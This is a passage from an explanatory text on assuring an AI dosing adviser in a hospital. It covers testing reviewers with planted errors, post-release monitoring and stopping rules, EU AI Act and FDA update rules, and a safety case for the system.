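Whatever the display, the hospital has to find out how many errors its reviewers catch. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways to assess reviewers. An auditor with a checklist can confirm that they have been trained and that a stop button exists. This is cheap, but the reviewers may still miss most errors. A study can instead measure whether they notice wrong outputs and override them correctly. Langer and colleagues note that such studies need expertise and money, and that their results may not apply elsewhere. They suggest using a study when a checklist doesn't give a clear result. A checklist alone is too weak for a system that recommends doses to children.

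The hospital can run such a study by planting errors in the normal flow of recommendations. Airports similarly test baggage screeners by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The pharmacists know that some recommendations are false but not which ones. The software records each response to a planted error, then reveals the error and blocks the dose. It also has to record how often the pharmacists reject correct recommendations.

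If the pharmacists catch 65 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate could be as low as about 56%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, they would miss about 220 of the possible 500 errors a year, instead of 175. The bound for the drip cell would rise from 0.35% to 0.44%, still within the hospital's limit.

Planted errors can make reviewers look better than they are. If one recommendation in 20 is false, pharmacists will probably be more alert than when real errors appear once in a thousand. The results also depend on the kind of error, since missing steps are harder to notice than contradictions. The hospital should plant errors that resemble the adviser's real mistakes, in roughly the proportions in which those mistakes occur.

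A model's real errors may also occur in the cases that confuse pharmacists. Amoei and colleagues give a hypothetical audit of 1,000 cases in which clinicians are wrong on 9.5%, the model on 7.5%, and both on 1.5%. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 0.71%, so the overlap is about twice what chance would produce. They suggest that a hospital might refuse a model whose overlap is more than 1.2 times the chance level.

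That standard is very hard to meet. By their own calculation, a clinician and a model whose errors are independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. When an audit is too small to be conclusive, they advise the hospital to judge more cases or restrict the model's use. They also recommend that a second clinician review any case on which the first clinician and the model disagree.

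### Watching the adviser after release

Incident reports cover only the errors that somebody noticed. To find the others, the hospital has to recheck a random sample of the adviser's recommendations, including ones that everyone accepted. It also needs a rule, set before release, for when to stop using the adviser. Without one, staff who have come to depend on the adviser may find a reason to excuse each error.

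For example, two pharmacists could recheck 300 randomly chosen recommendations a month. The hospital would pause the adviser if three or more of the 300 were wrong, or immediately after any error that could have killed a child.

| True error rate | Chance that a month's audit finds three or more errors |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 58% |
| 2% | 94% |

An adviser with an error rate of 0.1% would have about a 4% chance of an unnecessary pause over a year. The rule would quickly catch a rise to 2%, but a rise to 1% could easily go unnoticed for a month or two. A larger sample would shorten that delay.

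Software can check for simpler signs of trouble every day. Records may get longer, a larger share of cases may come from one test cell, or the input rules may start to reject more cases. Any of these suggests that the cases on the wards no longer match those in the test. A fall in the number of overrides is harder to interpret, because the adviser may have improved or the pharmacists may have stopped reading its advice. Another round of planted errors can show which explanation is right. Amoei and colleagues add that a model can become more accurate on average while its remaining errors shift to cases that clinicians also get wrong, so the hospital should periodically remeasure the overlap between the model's errors and the clinicians' errors.

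Supplier updates are a more sudden risk. The purchase contract should fix the model's version and guarantee notice of any change. Amoei and colleagues also want buyers to insist on access to logs and the right to run a model in "silent mode", in which it processes real cases but staff don't see its answers. They would name people who can pause the tool and who must order a new audit after any material version change. For the dosing adviser, that means rerunning the whole map. A new prompt or record template also requires new tests, even if the model stays the same.

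### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life, and providers must declare the accuracy figures in the instructions for use.

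*Article 26* covers organisations, such as hospitals, that use a high-risk system. They must assign overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor how the system works. If they control the input data, they must make sure it is sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. They must keep any logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend it and alert the supplier and the authorities.

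None of these articles sets a maximum error rate or a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A supplier could declare an overall accuracy that hides the dosing adviser's faulty cell. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any form of oversight could count as compliant.

These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The National Law Review lists medical devices in the second group, so the 2028 date would probably apply to a dosing adviser sold as a medical device. Medical-device law continues to apply in the meantime.

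The regulation exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before those dates until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where existing product law protects people well enough to replace some of the Act's requirements, so the duties for medical devices could still change.

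In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers get advance approval for planned updates. Its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely effects. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), the manufacturer can then make the covered changes without a new application for each one.

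Under the FDA's December 2024 version of the guidance, the manufacturer sets acceptance criteria in advance and compares the modified device with the original and the latest version, using test data that the developers haven't had access to. If a change fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it records the result and doesn't release the change. The guidance isn't binding, but departing from an authorised plan can lead to legal action.

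A plan that allowed no new errors in the approved cells would have kept the patched adviser, with its six regressions, off the wards. The changes a plan describes must be specific enough to verify. A manufacturer that builds its adviser on another company's model would probably struggle to meet this condition, because it may not know what the next version of that model will change.

### The safety case

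A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. British regulators require operators of offshore oil platforms to write one. The argument starts with a main claim and breaks it into smaller claims that evidence can support or disprove.

For the dosing adviser, the main claim might be that no more than 250 wrong doses a year get past the pharmacists, who check every recommendation in the first year.

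| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser is wrong in at most 1% of the 50,000 cases in approved cells | 597 error-free tests in each cell | Test cases that are easier than those on the wards |
| At most 250 excluded records a year get past the filter | A test of the filter on past records | A new way of writing weights |
| Pharmacists catch at least 56% of errors | 100 planted errors | Real errors that are harder to spot |
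| The hospital will notice if the adviser gets much worse | Monthly audits and the stopping rule | A rise too small for 300 cases to reveal |

If the first and third claims hold, up to about 220 errors a year remain. The excluded records that slip through add about 14 more, if the adviser gets 13% of them wrong and the pharmacists catch 56% of those errors. The total of about 234 is below 250. This total is less certain than any single row, because the main claim can fail if any supporting claim fails.

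The operating range defines where the main claim is supposed to hold, and the map of test cells supports the table's first row. The other rows need separate evidence, however thoroughly the hospital has tested the model. The table also can't settle whether 250 wrong doses are acceptable, because that depends on how many the wards have now and how serious the errors are.

People who want a system approved can easily write a persuasive case for it, so the hospital should ask someone with no stake in the project to look for the weakest row. The hospital also has to revise the case when the facts change. For instance, if the night shift has no pharmacist, the third claim is false for every dose given at night, so the hospital has to recalculate the total or switch the adviser off until morning.
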